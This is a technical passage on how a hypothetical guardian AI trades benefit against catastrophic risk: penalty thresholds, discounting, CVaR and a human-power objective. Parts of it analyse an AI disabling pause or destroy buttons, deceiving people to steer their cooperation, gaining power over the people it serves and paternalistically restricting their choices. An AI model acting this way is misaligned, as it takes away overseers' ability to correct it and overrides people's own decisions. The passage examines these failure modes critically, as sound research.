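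The weight needed to make the AI choose Forbid depends on which options are available. If better supervision cut the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion, M would have to exceed about 50 billion before the AI chose Forbid. An AI with a weight of 100,000 forbids the technology in the original example, but supervises it once the chance of catastrophe under supervision falls below about 0.05%. An AI with true lexical priority would still choose Forbid. The finite weight is easier to defend because it avoids Stefánsson's objection about tiny risks.

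Jiang and colleagues show that an infinite weight amounts to a worst-case constraint. The agent considers only policies that never break the limit and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If no such policy exists, every option scores minus infinity and the agent ranks them all equally, as it would under maximin. With a large finite weight, the agent would still choose the safest option, as it would under lexical priority.

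### Penalties large enough to prevent failure

Several researchers have calculated how large a penalty must be before an agent avoids failure whenever it can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) addresses the difficulty that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car moving too fast and too close to a pedestrian will hit them even if the driver brakes at once. The paper calls such states irrecoverable and assumes that failure follows within H steps of entering one. It also assumes that each action has only one possible result.

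After a violation, the agent receives a penalty of C at every step forever. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and γ the discount factor. The calculation has three steps:

1. An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, so its return is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).
2. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min forever, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ).
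3. Safe actions are always better if the first amount is smaller than the second, which means that C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and a violation follows within 10 steps, any C above about 0.11 is enough. The penalty can be this small because it continues forever and the agent discounts later steps only slightly.

Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent that is unsure how the world works. The agent considers a set of possible results for each action and assumes the worst one will happen, as in a robust MDP. If the true result is always in the set, and some action looks at least as good as earning r_min forever, the agent's preferred action is safe. When they tested a practical version of the method on simulated robots, it earned rewards similar to those of several other methods and committed far fewer safety violations.

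Massiani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a penalty p that the agent pays only once. They assume that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever, and that once it leaves the set of such states, it fails within a time T. A doomed agent collects at most a reward of R per unit of time until it fails. If τ measures how far ahead the agent looks and V_min is the value of the least valuable safe state, the penalty is large enough when

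p > (Rτ − V_min) × e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Above this threshold, the agent's best policy is safe and has the highest reward possible for a safe policy. Raising the penalty further does not change this policy, because a safe agent never incurs the penalty. In theory, a designer who wants zero risk can therefore set an enormous penalty, but in practice a very large one can make learning slow or unstable. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds for agents that use neural networks.

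The threshold also depends on whether the agent can earn ordinary reward through dangerous behavior. In one simulation, a satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for settling at the right height, any positive penalty kept it safe. When it earned up to 1 per step for being near that height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while passing through on its way to a crash.

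Both results assume that actions have certain outcomes and that complete safety is possible. They do not help an AI choose between Permit and Supervise, which both carry some risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance and define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe end state. Their agent does not discount later rewards. To make it safe whatever the ordinary rewards are, the reward for entering an unsafe state must be below

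(R_min − R_max) × D / K

and also below R_min, the lowest ordinary reward. R_max is the highest ordinary reward. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to reach an end state. K, which they call controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. To calculate it, we take the largest difference in that chance between two policies, over all starting states, and then find the pair of policies for which this difference is smallest.

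In the running example, benefits range from 0 to 100, the AI makes one decision, and the smallest difference in risk between two options is 0.1 percentage points. The formula gives −100 × 1 / 0.001 = −100,000. A weight above 100,000 therefore makes the AI choose the safest option for any benefits between 0 and 100. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy for all rewards. This is too strong, because a weight of 60,000 makes the AI choose Forbid with the original benefits.

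K is hard to estimate, so the paper's practical algorithm leaves it out and sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. For the guardian AI, that gap would start at about 100, far below 4,340, and the AI would permit the technology. The algorithm raises the penalty as the agent enters more unsafe states, so it suits a robot in a simulator much better than an AI that must not make a single mistake.

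### Catastrophes in the distant future

An agent that discounts the future needs a larger penalty because it gives less weight to penalties that come later. In the formula from Thomas and colleagues, the threshold depends on γ^H, the weight the agent gives to an event H steps away. If a violation can take up to 100 steps instead of 10, the threshold rises from 0.11 to 1.7 for an agent with γ = 0.99, and from 1.9 to about 37,600 for a more short-sighted agent with γ = 0.9.

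The factor e^(T/τ) has the same effect in the formula from Massiani and colleagues. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains a point per unit of time while it falls. With τ = 1, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 295 if it takes five.

A survival weight in a discounted MDP shrinks in the same way. Suppose the guardian AI has a weight of 10,000, a catastrophe would occur 50 years after the decision, and the expected benefits are unchanged.

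| Discount factor per year | Weight after 50 years of discounting | Choice | Original weight needed to choose Supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Supervise | 4,340 |
| 0.99 | 6,050 | Supervise | about 7,200 |
| 0.97 | 2,181 | Permit | about 19,900 |
| 0.95 | 769 | Permit | about 56,400 |
| 0.90 | 52 | Permit | about 842,000 |

With a weight of 10,000 on survival and a discount factor of 0.97, which looks mild, the AI permits the technology. A designer who read only the weight would expect the AI to supervise it. We can infer little about an AI's caution from the weight unless we also know the discount factor and how long the catastrophe would take.

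A designer can correct for this by dividing the penalty at time t by γ^t, as Jiang and colleagues do. A catastrophe then counts the same whenever it happens, while ordinary rewards are still discounted. The designer can also penalise the agent earlier. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend putting the penalty on the first. For an engineered organism that nobody could recall, the designer would penalise the release rather than the extinction decades later. This requires knowing which releases lead to disaster, and Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know exactly where the safe states end.

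### Weights and constraints in building control

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares weights and constraints on a less dangerous problem, the heating and cooling of simulated office buildings. The task comes from a competition in which one program has to control buildings it has never controlled before. The competition scores each program by a weighted sum of lost comfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). The paper treats a comfortable temperature in every zone as the requirement, and energy and carbon as the costs.

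The experiments began with a planner, which used a model of the building to predict the result of each action and picked the best one every five minutes. In one version, the planner considered only actions that it predicted would keep every zone comfortable, whenever such actions existed. In the other versions, it could consider any action but added a penalty, with weight w, for each degree outside the comfortable range. The table gives the scores in thousandths, and lower is better.

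| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

As the theory predicts, a high enough weight gives the same result as the constraint. The threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which economists call its shadow price. It measures how much cost the planner could save by accepting slightly more discomfort. On the training scenarios, the shadow price was about 0.15 in the units of the competition's score. The competition's weight on comfort, 0.6, is 3.9 times as high, so the best policy under its scoring keeps people comfortable.

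A weight of 10,000 did best on the training scenarios, but on the new buildings it did 3.9% worse than the constraint, because some of those buildings had higher shadow prices. The losses were concentrated in a few places, with scores 11.6% worse in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Similarly, a survival weight tuned on modestly profitable technologies might be too low for a more profitable one, because the AI would have to give up more benefit for each unit of safety.

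A penalty sometimes does better than a constraint. Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs as if comfort mattered less. When the weight on comfort was below the shadow price of 0.15, a suitable penalty outperformed the constraint by up to 28%, because keeping everyone comfortable sacrificed more than the comfort was worth. This supports using a weight when the designer knows how bad the harm is, and a constraint when the designer knows only how much of it to allow.

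They then trained neural networks to control the buildings, treating comfort in three ways. One group was rewarded using the competition's fixed weights. Another had a multiplier that rose while discomfort exceeded a threshold. In the last group, a projection step replaced each action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep people comfortable. The losses below are also in thousandths, and the total includes comfort.

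| Treatment of comfort | Total loss after 50,000 steps | After 400,000 steps | After 3 million steps | Comfort loss after 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 92.3 | 49.9 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Adjustable multiplier | 93.2 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The projected agents kept people comfortable from the start and led early on, but later became worse at saving energy. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. They suggest that the learning method may have credited the agent for the action it proposed instead of the one the building received. The agents with an adjustable multiplier ended with the lowest loss. These comparisons use only three runs per method up to 400,000 steps and two after that.

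The fixed weight failed even though it was almost four times the shadow price on the training scenarios. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would have kept people comfortable, but the trained agent's comfort loss was about as high after 3 million steps as after 50,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, because all the zones in a building shared one reward and the agent could not easily tell which zone had caused a penalty. The adjustable multiplier eventually reached 50 in one run and 61 in the other, which made discomfort count roughly 200 times its shadow price. An agent can therefore need a far higher weight to learn a requirement than the one that makes the requirement worth meeting.

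A guardian AI would face a harder version of this problem. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the penalty would appear in only one simulated run in a thousand, so even if a designer chose a weight that implies Forbid, the AI could still learn to permit the action. Projection avoids this weak signal but needs a model that can predict which actions meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues note that projection becomes approximate or computationally demanding when the requirement concerns outcomes that are distant or depend on chance, and the catastrophes a guardian AI is meant to prevent are distant and also depend on chance.

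## A human-power objective worked through

A designer who penalises catastrophe must decide how heavily to weigh it against ordinary benefits. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure both on one scale, people's power to reach their goals. An AI with their objective tries to preserve and increase this power, so it avoids catastrophes, which reduce it. The paper states no explicit limit on the chance of catastrophe, but its formulas imply one.

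### From goals to bits

A goal, in this objective, is any condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as living in Paris or having a cure for a disease. The AI does not try to find out which goals people actually have. It works with a set of possible goals and a model of how a person with each goal would behave, mistakes included. A person's capability for a goal is 1 if the world already meets it. Otherwise,

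capability now = γ_h × expected capability after the next step

The discount factor γ_h is slightly below 1, so the capability is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. If γ_h is 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90.

The person's individual power I adds up the capabilities c_g for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ c_g^ζ

Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so two goals give 1 bit and 1,024 give 10. The exponent ζ on each goal's success probability is above 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, four goals that each succeed half the time add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

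Earlier work on AI that empowers people mostly used a different measure, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of (mutual information between action and resulting state)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much we learn about the result from knowing the action. If eight buttons each open a different door, the person has 3 bits of empowerment, and if they all open the same door, the person has none. Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is at least as high as the channel capacity when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice, ζ is 1, and there is one goal per outcome.

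The two measures differ when people make mistakes. An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer a person as many options as possible. In a simple model where β describes how reliably the person picks the option they want, an AI with the new objective would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

Empowering only one person can also harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence over future states in small simulated worlds. A bystander shared the space, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. The training objective neither rewarded nor penalized changes in the bystander's influence. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced that influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on conditions.

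### People, time and uncertainty

Heitzig and Potham's AI counts everyone. It combines individual power across people, then across time, then across the possible futures.

| What the AI combines | Formula | Effect of a larger parameter |
|---|---|---|
| People | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power |
| Time | T = −log₂ Σ γ_r^t 2^(−ηP) | η gives more weight to the times with the least power |
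| Possible futures | L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)] | ρ gives more weight to the worst futures |

Here t counts steps from now, and γ_r is the AI's own discount factor. All three formulas work the same way. We can think of 2^(−ξI) as a person's shortage of power. If ξ is 1, each extra bit of power halves the shortage, so a person with 1 bit has a shortage of 0.5 and a person with 10 bits has one of about 0.001. Two people with 5 bits each have a total shortage of 0.06, but if one has 1 bit and the other has 9, the total is 0.50, so the AI strongly prefers the equal split.

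### How far the axioms force the exponential

Under an independence axiom, if a person has the same power in two situations, that level of power should not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with some technical conditions, this means that the AI must add up a separate term for each person. Under a second axiom, delay invariance, the ranking should not change if all capabilities shrink by the same factor. Because individual power is a logarithm, such a shrinkage subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power. Only linear and exponential terms keep the ranking of sums unchanged under every such shift. Requiring aversion to inequality then leaves only −2^(−ξI).

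Similar arguments apply to time and uncertainty, but in each case they leave three possibilities: a plain average, an exponential that gives more weight to the worst cases, and an exponential that gives more weight to the best. The axioms therefore allow an AI that is neutral about risk to T or even seeks it. Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty.

The proofs also have a gap. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to meet at least one of a person's possible goals, which keeps individual power from falling below 0 bits. But a goal that is already met has a capability of exactly 1, so a person's capabilities can never all shrink together, and delay invariance, as they state it for individuals and groups, never applies. They avoid this in the proofs by letting power take any value, including negative ones. The exponential is a reasonable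 choice, but the requirements together do not strictly force it.

### An entropic criterion over bits

The formula for uncertainty is the entropic criterion, which researchers usually write as

−(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)]

for an uncertain quantity X and a coefficient of caution a. The result is the guaranteed amount that the agent considers as good as the gamble. It is close to the mean of X when a is small, and it approaches the worst outcome as a grows. If X is T and a is ρ × ln 2, L is exactly ρ times this amount, so L and the entropic criterion rank all policies in the same way.

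Suppose T is equally likely to be 5 or 15 bits. The average is 10, but with ρ at 1 the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 6 bits or so. With ρ at 0.1, it is worth about 9.2. The function has the same shape as the one economists use for diminishing marginal utility, but it applies to bits. Because each bit already stands for a doubling of options, an AI that is moderately cautious about bits is very cautious about options.

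### The implied risk limit

Heitzig and Potham do not derive a limit on the chance of catastrophe. The derivation and numbers below are not theirs, but the derivation uses only their formulas.

Consider one person and one step. The person has B bits of power now, and the AI can keep things as they are or take a gamble. With probability p, the gamble destroys all the person's options and leaves 0 bits. Otherwise, it raises the person's power to U bits. With one person and one step, P is ξI and T is ηP, so the three parameters merge into a single number, κ = ξ × η × ρ, and the objective becomes

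L = −log₂ E[2^(−κI)]

The AI prefers the gamble if it makes the expected value of 2^(−κI) smaller:

p + (1 − p) × 2^(−κU) < 2^(−κB)

The loss contributes p because 2⁰ is 1. As U grows, the second term on the left shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. However large the upside, the AI therefore accepts the gamble only if

p < 2^(−κB)

| Power now | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
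| 1 bit (2 options) | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 bits (32 options) | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 bits (1,024 options) | 3% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 20 bits (about a million options) | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |

The objective thus implies a risk limit that tightens as people have more to lose. With κ at 1, the limit is one divided by the number of options they have now. This seems right for a society with good prospects, which has little reason to gamble. But the AI may take large risks with people who have few options. With κ at 1, it could accept a nearly 50% chance of wiping out the options of someone who has only two.

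A smaller upside lowers the limit. With κ at 1 and 10 bits to lose, a gamble that doubles the person's options is acceptable only if the chance of total loss is below about 0.05%. Below the limit, the AI still weighs benefit against risk, whereas a chance constraint treats all risks within its limit alike.

The limit also holds for larger groups, whatever their size, if everyone has B bits and would lose everything. The number of steps doesn't change it either, if the gain or the loss starts immediately and lasts. But the AI accepts a higher chance of loss when the gain comes first and the loss is delayed. Suppose γ_r is 0.99, κ and ρ are both 1, and people have 10 bits. If unlimited options arrive immediately and the loss follows 500 steps later, the AI accepts up to about a 15% chance of loss instead of 0.1%.

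To apply the formula to Permit, Supervise and Forbid, we treat the benefit as the number of options people have. They have 100, 60 or 10 options respectively, and a catastrophe leaves them with one. The AI permits the technology if κ is below about 0.91, supervises it if κ is between 0.91 and about 3, and forbids it if κ is higher. Because Forbid guarantees 10 options, a riskier choice can beat it only if that choice's chance of catastrophe is below 10^(−κ). When κ is 3, that limit is 0.1%, which equals the risk under Supervise.

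The AI sometimes exceeds the limit, because Heitzig and Potham have it choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. They do this in case the power measure leaves out something important. A parameter β_r sets how strongly the AI favours better actions. With β_r at 5, an AI choosing between the status quo and a gamble with unlimited upside still gambles about 3% of the time when the chance of total loss is twice the limit. An AI that faces many such choices would eventually take one of the gambles.

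### What changed from the 2025 version

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set ξ to 1, required η to be above 1 and took a plain average over possible futures, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the 2026 version. Their AI was still cautious, because the quantity it averaged was already an exponential of power. With these settings κ equaled η, so κ was always above 1 and the implied limit for a person with 10 bits was always below 0.1%. The 2026 version allows any positive ξ, η and ρ, so a designer can choose a much looser limit.

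The older AI also assumed that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gave it a reason to make binding commitments, because people who know what a button does can use it. The newer objective can be used with any model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI would still make binding commitments in a simple case with one perfectly rational person.

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but the 2025 paper tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. With η at 1.1, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing the person's goal. This is encouraging evidence that such an AI can be helpful, but the grid contained no danger, so the experiment did not test the robot's caution. For a person with 10 bits, the settings imply a limit of about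 0.05%.

### How the objective represents death

The implied limit depends on counting the loss of all options as 0 bits, and the 2026 paper does not model death. The 2025 supplement comes closest, with a person who may fall into a permanent coma. The person stays in the model and can reach only one goal, staying alive, which makes 0 bits at every later step. Extinction counts in the same way only under these assumptions:

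- **The dead stay in the sum over people.** One of the axioms says that adding a person with unlimited power must not change P. If death removed people from the sum, the AI would therefore treat them as if they had unlimited power, and killing someone would raise its score.
- **Extinction is a lasting state.** The axioms treat the end of a run like a future of unlimited power. Suppose γ_r is 0.99 and κ and ρ are 1. Over a long run, a person who lives on with 5 bits has a total shortage of about 3.1. If the person dies and the run ends after one step at 0 bits, the total is only 1, so the AI would prefer the death. If the dead state continues, the total is about 100.
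- **An empty world meets only one of each person's possible goals.** This is doubtful if the goals include the absence of something, such as war or malaria. If extinction met 32 of a person's goals, it would count as 5 bits, and with κ at 1 the limit for someone with 10 bits would rise from 0.1% to about 3%.

A designer would have to write all three assumptions into the AI's model of the world. Even then, the AI would rate killing everyone no worse than leaving everyone alive but without any choices.

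### Protecting a person's last bit

In Corollary 4.1, Heitzig and Potham consider taking away a person's last choice, so that their power falls from 1 bit to 0, while k other people start with 1 bit each. They prove that no increase in the others' power can make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person when ξ is 1 and 1,023 others when ξ is 10.

The protection is weak at low values of ξ. With ξ at 1, the AI would take away one person's last choice if this raised two others from two options each to slightly more than four. The AI would refuse to do this for any gain to eight billion others, each starting with 1 bit, only if ξ were about 33 or higher.

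Because κ includes ξ, such a high value also raises κ. If η and ρ are 1, κ is also 33, and people with 10 bits get a risk limit of 2^(−330), so the AI would reject practically every risk of total loss. A designer could bring κ back to about 1 by setting η to 0.03, which the 2025 version did not allow, but the AI would then give less weight to periods in which people have little power. The objective does not separate fairness between people from caution about catastrophe, so the designer has to set the parameters together.

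### Confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham also prove results about simple situations in which an AI takes orders. In one, a person wants the AI to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI decides in advance how many confirmations to require, and if the person's answers conflict, they start again. With γ_h at 0.99, the results are:

| Confirmations | Chance of the right action | Capability after discounting for delay |
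|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The AI asks once, because the delay from a second confirmation would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The 2025 version gave two confirmations because its formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round. Both calculations assume that the AI values only the person's immediate power. An AI that also valued later power would have another reason to delay an irreversible action, since the person keeps the choice until the AI acts. It would eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not reach the goal.

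In another result, an AI that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons enables the pause button and disables the destroy button for most settings. Each working button gives the person more options, but the person has fewer options while the AI is not running, and destruction makes that loss permanent.

In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person can reach 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. They call these quantities bits, but their calculation uses them as numbers of goals. The AI keeps the pause button enabled as long as the person's chance of pausing it at each step is below about 9%. If the chance of pausing is 1%, the same formulas imply that the AI also enables the destroy button only if the chance of its use is below about 0.08% per step.

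The result for the pause button depends on pauses being short. The proof assumes that the AI has the same chance of being paused at every step, whatever happened before, so most pauses last one step. If the person instead pressed the button with the same small probability whether the AI was running or paused, pauses could last a long time, and the AI would disable the button once this probability exceeded about 0.1%. People are most likely to want a long pause when they suspect that something is wrong with the AI, and an AI that overestimates its own usefulness would be the least willing to allow one.

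### When protection restricts the people protected

Heitzig and Potham offer the 2026 paper's claims about preventing harm as conjectures, "without formal analysis". They expect the AI to withhold the means of self-harm unless misuse is very unlikely, and to be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others. They also expect it to follow social norms and usually to divide resources equally. The AI might also behave in less welcome ways, by gaining more power than the people it serves or by deceiving people about one another when false beliefs would give them more power.

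The 2025 supplement supports some of these conjectures with worked examples. In one about deception, two people each do best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. The AI falsely convinces each of them that the other will defect, so both cooperate. Each then has a 75% chance of success, which is fairer than the outcome with accurate beliefs, where one would have a 100% chance and the other 33%.

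In the coma example, the AI can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person otherwise has about 100 options, and γ_r is 0.99. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the AI provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at any step is below about one in a million. This is far stricter than the 1% limit for a gamble with unlimited upside, because the pill adds at most one option to the 100 and the loss never ends.

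The same arithmetic applies to risks that people ordinarily choose for themselves. Suppose someone with 1,024 options wants to climb a dangerous mountain, and the AI can close the path. With κ at 1 and a single step, leaving the path open adds one option, so the AI closes it if the chance that the person climbs and dies is above about one in a million. The formula has no term for whether the person accepts the risk. It also gives the climb no extra weight if the person wants it more than anything else, because the AI treats all possible goals alike.

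Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use power as a constraint instead of an objective. The AI would help its user with other tasks but take only actions that keep expected long-term power at or above its present level. This constraint would not help the climber, because leaving the path open lowers expected long-term power, and the AI could leave it open only if it offset that loss elsewhere.

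Restrictions are easier to justify when one person's choice endangers others. A laboratory that releases a dangerous organism risks the options of people who never agreed to the release, and a strict limit protects them. A guardian AI could therefore apply the objective to risks that people impose on others and leave people free to take risks that affect only themselves. Its designer would have to add a rule about consent, because the power measure does not include one.

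## How conservatism adds up over time

A guardian AI would make decisions about dangerous technologies for centuries, and a risk that looks acceptable for one year can add up to a large one if it recurs. If there is an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. To keep the total risk over that period to 1%, the AI would have to limit the yearly risk to about 0.001%.

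| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose the AI chooses between Permit, Supervise and Forbid every year for a thousand years, and a catastrophe ends all later benefit. If the chance of catastrophe is limited to 0.1% a year, the AI always supervises. Its expected benefit over the thousand years is about 37,900 units, but the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 63%. If the limit is 0.001% a year, the AI always forbids and collects 10,000 units. If there is instead a single limit of 1% for the whole thousand years, the AI can supervise in ten years and must forbid in the other 990. Its expected benefit is then about 10,400 units if the supervised years come first.

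The single limit works only if the AI keeps count of the risks it has already taken. After ten supervised years without a catastrophe, a new forecast no longer includes the risk from those years. An AI that applied the 1% limit afresh would conclude it could supervise for another ten years. If it did this every decade, it would supervise for the whole millennium, and the chance of survival would fall back to 37%. Hansson's point that cautious decisions can add up to an incautious policy applies here, even though no forecast exceeds the limit.

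### Dangers that arrive in stages

With CVaR, repetition instead makes the AI more cautious. At a tail level of 10%, the adversary in the dual form can make an event up to ten times as likely. If the AI applies CVaR afresh at three successive steps, the adversary can do this three times and raise an event's probability from 0.1% to 100%.

Suppose supervised use ends in catastrophe only if three safeguards fail one after another, each with a 10% chance. The total risk is 0.1%, as before. Supervise is worth 59.4 under whole-run CVaR at 10%. It is worth 0 under step-by-step CVaR, because the worst 10% of outcomes at each stage are exactly those in which the next safeguard fails.

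This extra caution can favour the more dangerous option. Suppose the 1% risk of Permit comes in a single step, such as an accidental release with no warning. At a tail level of 2%, whole-run CVaR is 57 for Supervise and 50 for Permit. Step-by-step CVaR is still 50 for Permit but 0 for Supervise, so the AI permits the technology. Supervise scores lower because its danger develops in stages that people can watch. If the designer's model merged the three failures into one step, the AI would choose Supervise again. The meaning of a step-by-step tail level therefore depends on how finely the designer divides time.

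### Time consistency

Applying CVaR once, to the whole run, avoids this buildup of conservatism, but an AI that does so may later have reason to abandon its own plan.

Suppose an AI judges each plan by the average of its worst 50% of outcomes (a tail level of 50%). A fair coin toss gives it either 100 or 0. If it gets 0, it can stop there or take a gamble that adds 40 or subtracts 20 with equal probability. Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes are those that follow a 0. They average 10 if the AI gambles and 0 if it stops, so it plans to gamble. Once it has received 0, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is −20 if it gambles and still 0 if it stops, so it now refuses to gamble.

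*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) formally defines time consistency, the property that CVaR lacks here. Suppose two plans have the same immediate result, and a criterion will rank the first at least as high as the second at the next stage, whatever happens in between. A time-consistent criterion must also rank the first at least as high now. In the coin example, the two plans are equally good after a win and stopping is better after a loss, yet before the toss CVaR favours gambling.

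An AI that recalculates at every step would announce that it will take the gamble and then refuse it. This is a serious fault in a system that people have to plan around. A city might evacuate a district so that the AI can try an emergency measure there, only for the AI to decide against the measure when the emergency comes.

Plain averages are time-consistent, so an AI with a fixed survival weight doesn't have this problem. The worst-case criterion is also time-consistent, and so is the entropic criterion if the agent does not discount later rewards. The conflict arises for CVaR at tail levels between the plain average and the worst case.

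### Keeping to the first plan

One remedy is to work out the best plan at the start and follow it even if a later calculation favors a different action. In the coin example, the AI gambles after a loss because it planned to. This gives the best whole-run CVaR, but the AI will sometimes take a risk that would be unacceptable if CVaR were recalculated at that moment with the same tail level. People who have just suffered a loss may not be reassured that the gamble looked prudent before the loss happened.

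A complete plan also needs an instruction for every possible history. If each year can turn out in two ways, there are over a billion histories after 30 years. Buffet and colleagues note that the agent can usually avoid storing them all by including the rewards so far in the state and choosing its action based on this enlarged state.

For CVaR, the extra number is the agent's distance from a benchmark it fixes at the start. This is c in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, where the agent tries to minimise its average shortfall below c. In the coin example, 40 is a suitable benchmark. After a loss, stopping leaves a shortfall of 40. Gambling leaves a shortfall of either 0 or 60, which averages 30, so the agent gambles as planned. The enlarged state makes the first plan much easier to compute and carry out, but the plan can still look reckless later.

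### A method that makes policies look safer than they are

The total of past rewards has no natural bounds, so it is awkward to store values for every possible total. Many researchers therefore preferred the method of Chow and colleagues, which uses the current tail level, y, as its extra number. Because y always lies between 0 and 1, a program can cover its range with a modest grid.

In 2023, Hau and colleagues published examples in which this method fails to find the best policy. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They prove that the method's estimate of a policy's whole-run CVaR is never too low but can be too high, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

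For example, suppose a fair coin decides between calm, which is worth 50, and a crisis. In a crisis, the AI can take a safe measure worth 20 or a risky one worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. At a tail level of 50%, the policy that uses the safe measure has a CVaR of 20, and the one that uses the risky measure has a CVaR of 25. No policy has a CVaR above 25, yet the method gives 31.25.

The error comes from the imagined adversary, which pushes the probability of the crisis towards certainty. This also raises y, and at a high enough y the agent switches to the risky measure, which has the better average. The adversary gains nothing by going further, so it stops at 62.5%. In reality, no adversary makes the agent switch. An agent that reaches the crisis takes one measure or the other, and its true CVaR depends on that measure alone.

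Godbout and Durand express this as a set of consistency conditions. The adversary's worst choice over whole histories must be achievable as a series of single-step choices, and the resulting values of y must lead the agent to the actions it actually takes. When no values of y satisfy all the conditions, the estimate is too high. For a policy that ignores y, the conditions can always be met and the estimate is exact.

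They also show that no repair can make the method produce a single policy that is optimal for every initial tail level, which is one of its main attractions. In their example, the best policies for tail levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with y at 50%, but each requires a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and y cannot take all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail level.

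Godbout and Durand list the method of Rigter and colleagues among those built on Chow's procedure. The average results for their betting game are still valid because they were measured in simulated runs, but it is less certain that the policies were the best available. The designer of a guardian AI should likewise measure a finished policy's CVaR by simulating it, instead of relying on the value that the training method reports.

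### A repair from 2026

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) fixes two problems with an earlier version of the benchmark by Bäuerle and Ott. In that version, the agent receives all its feedback at the end of the run, so it is hard to learn which actions helped. That version's update rule also converges to the right values only from carefully chosen starting guesses. From ordinary bounded guesses, it converges to zero everywhere, which gives the agent no guidance.

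Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at every step for reducing its shortfall. With a benchmark of 40, winning the coin toss cuts the shortfall from 40 to 0 and immediately gives a reward of 40. Losing the later gamble raises the shortfall from 40 to 60 and gives a reward of −20. The rewards over a run add up to the total reduction in shortfall, so the agent still pursues the same goal. Muni and colleagues prove that the new update rule converges to the correct values from any bounded starting guess.

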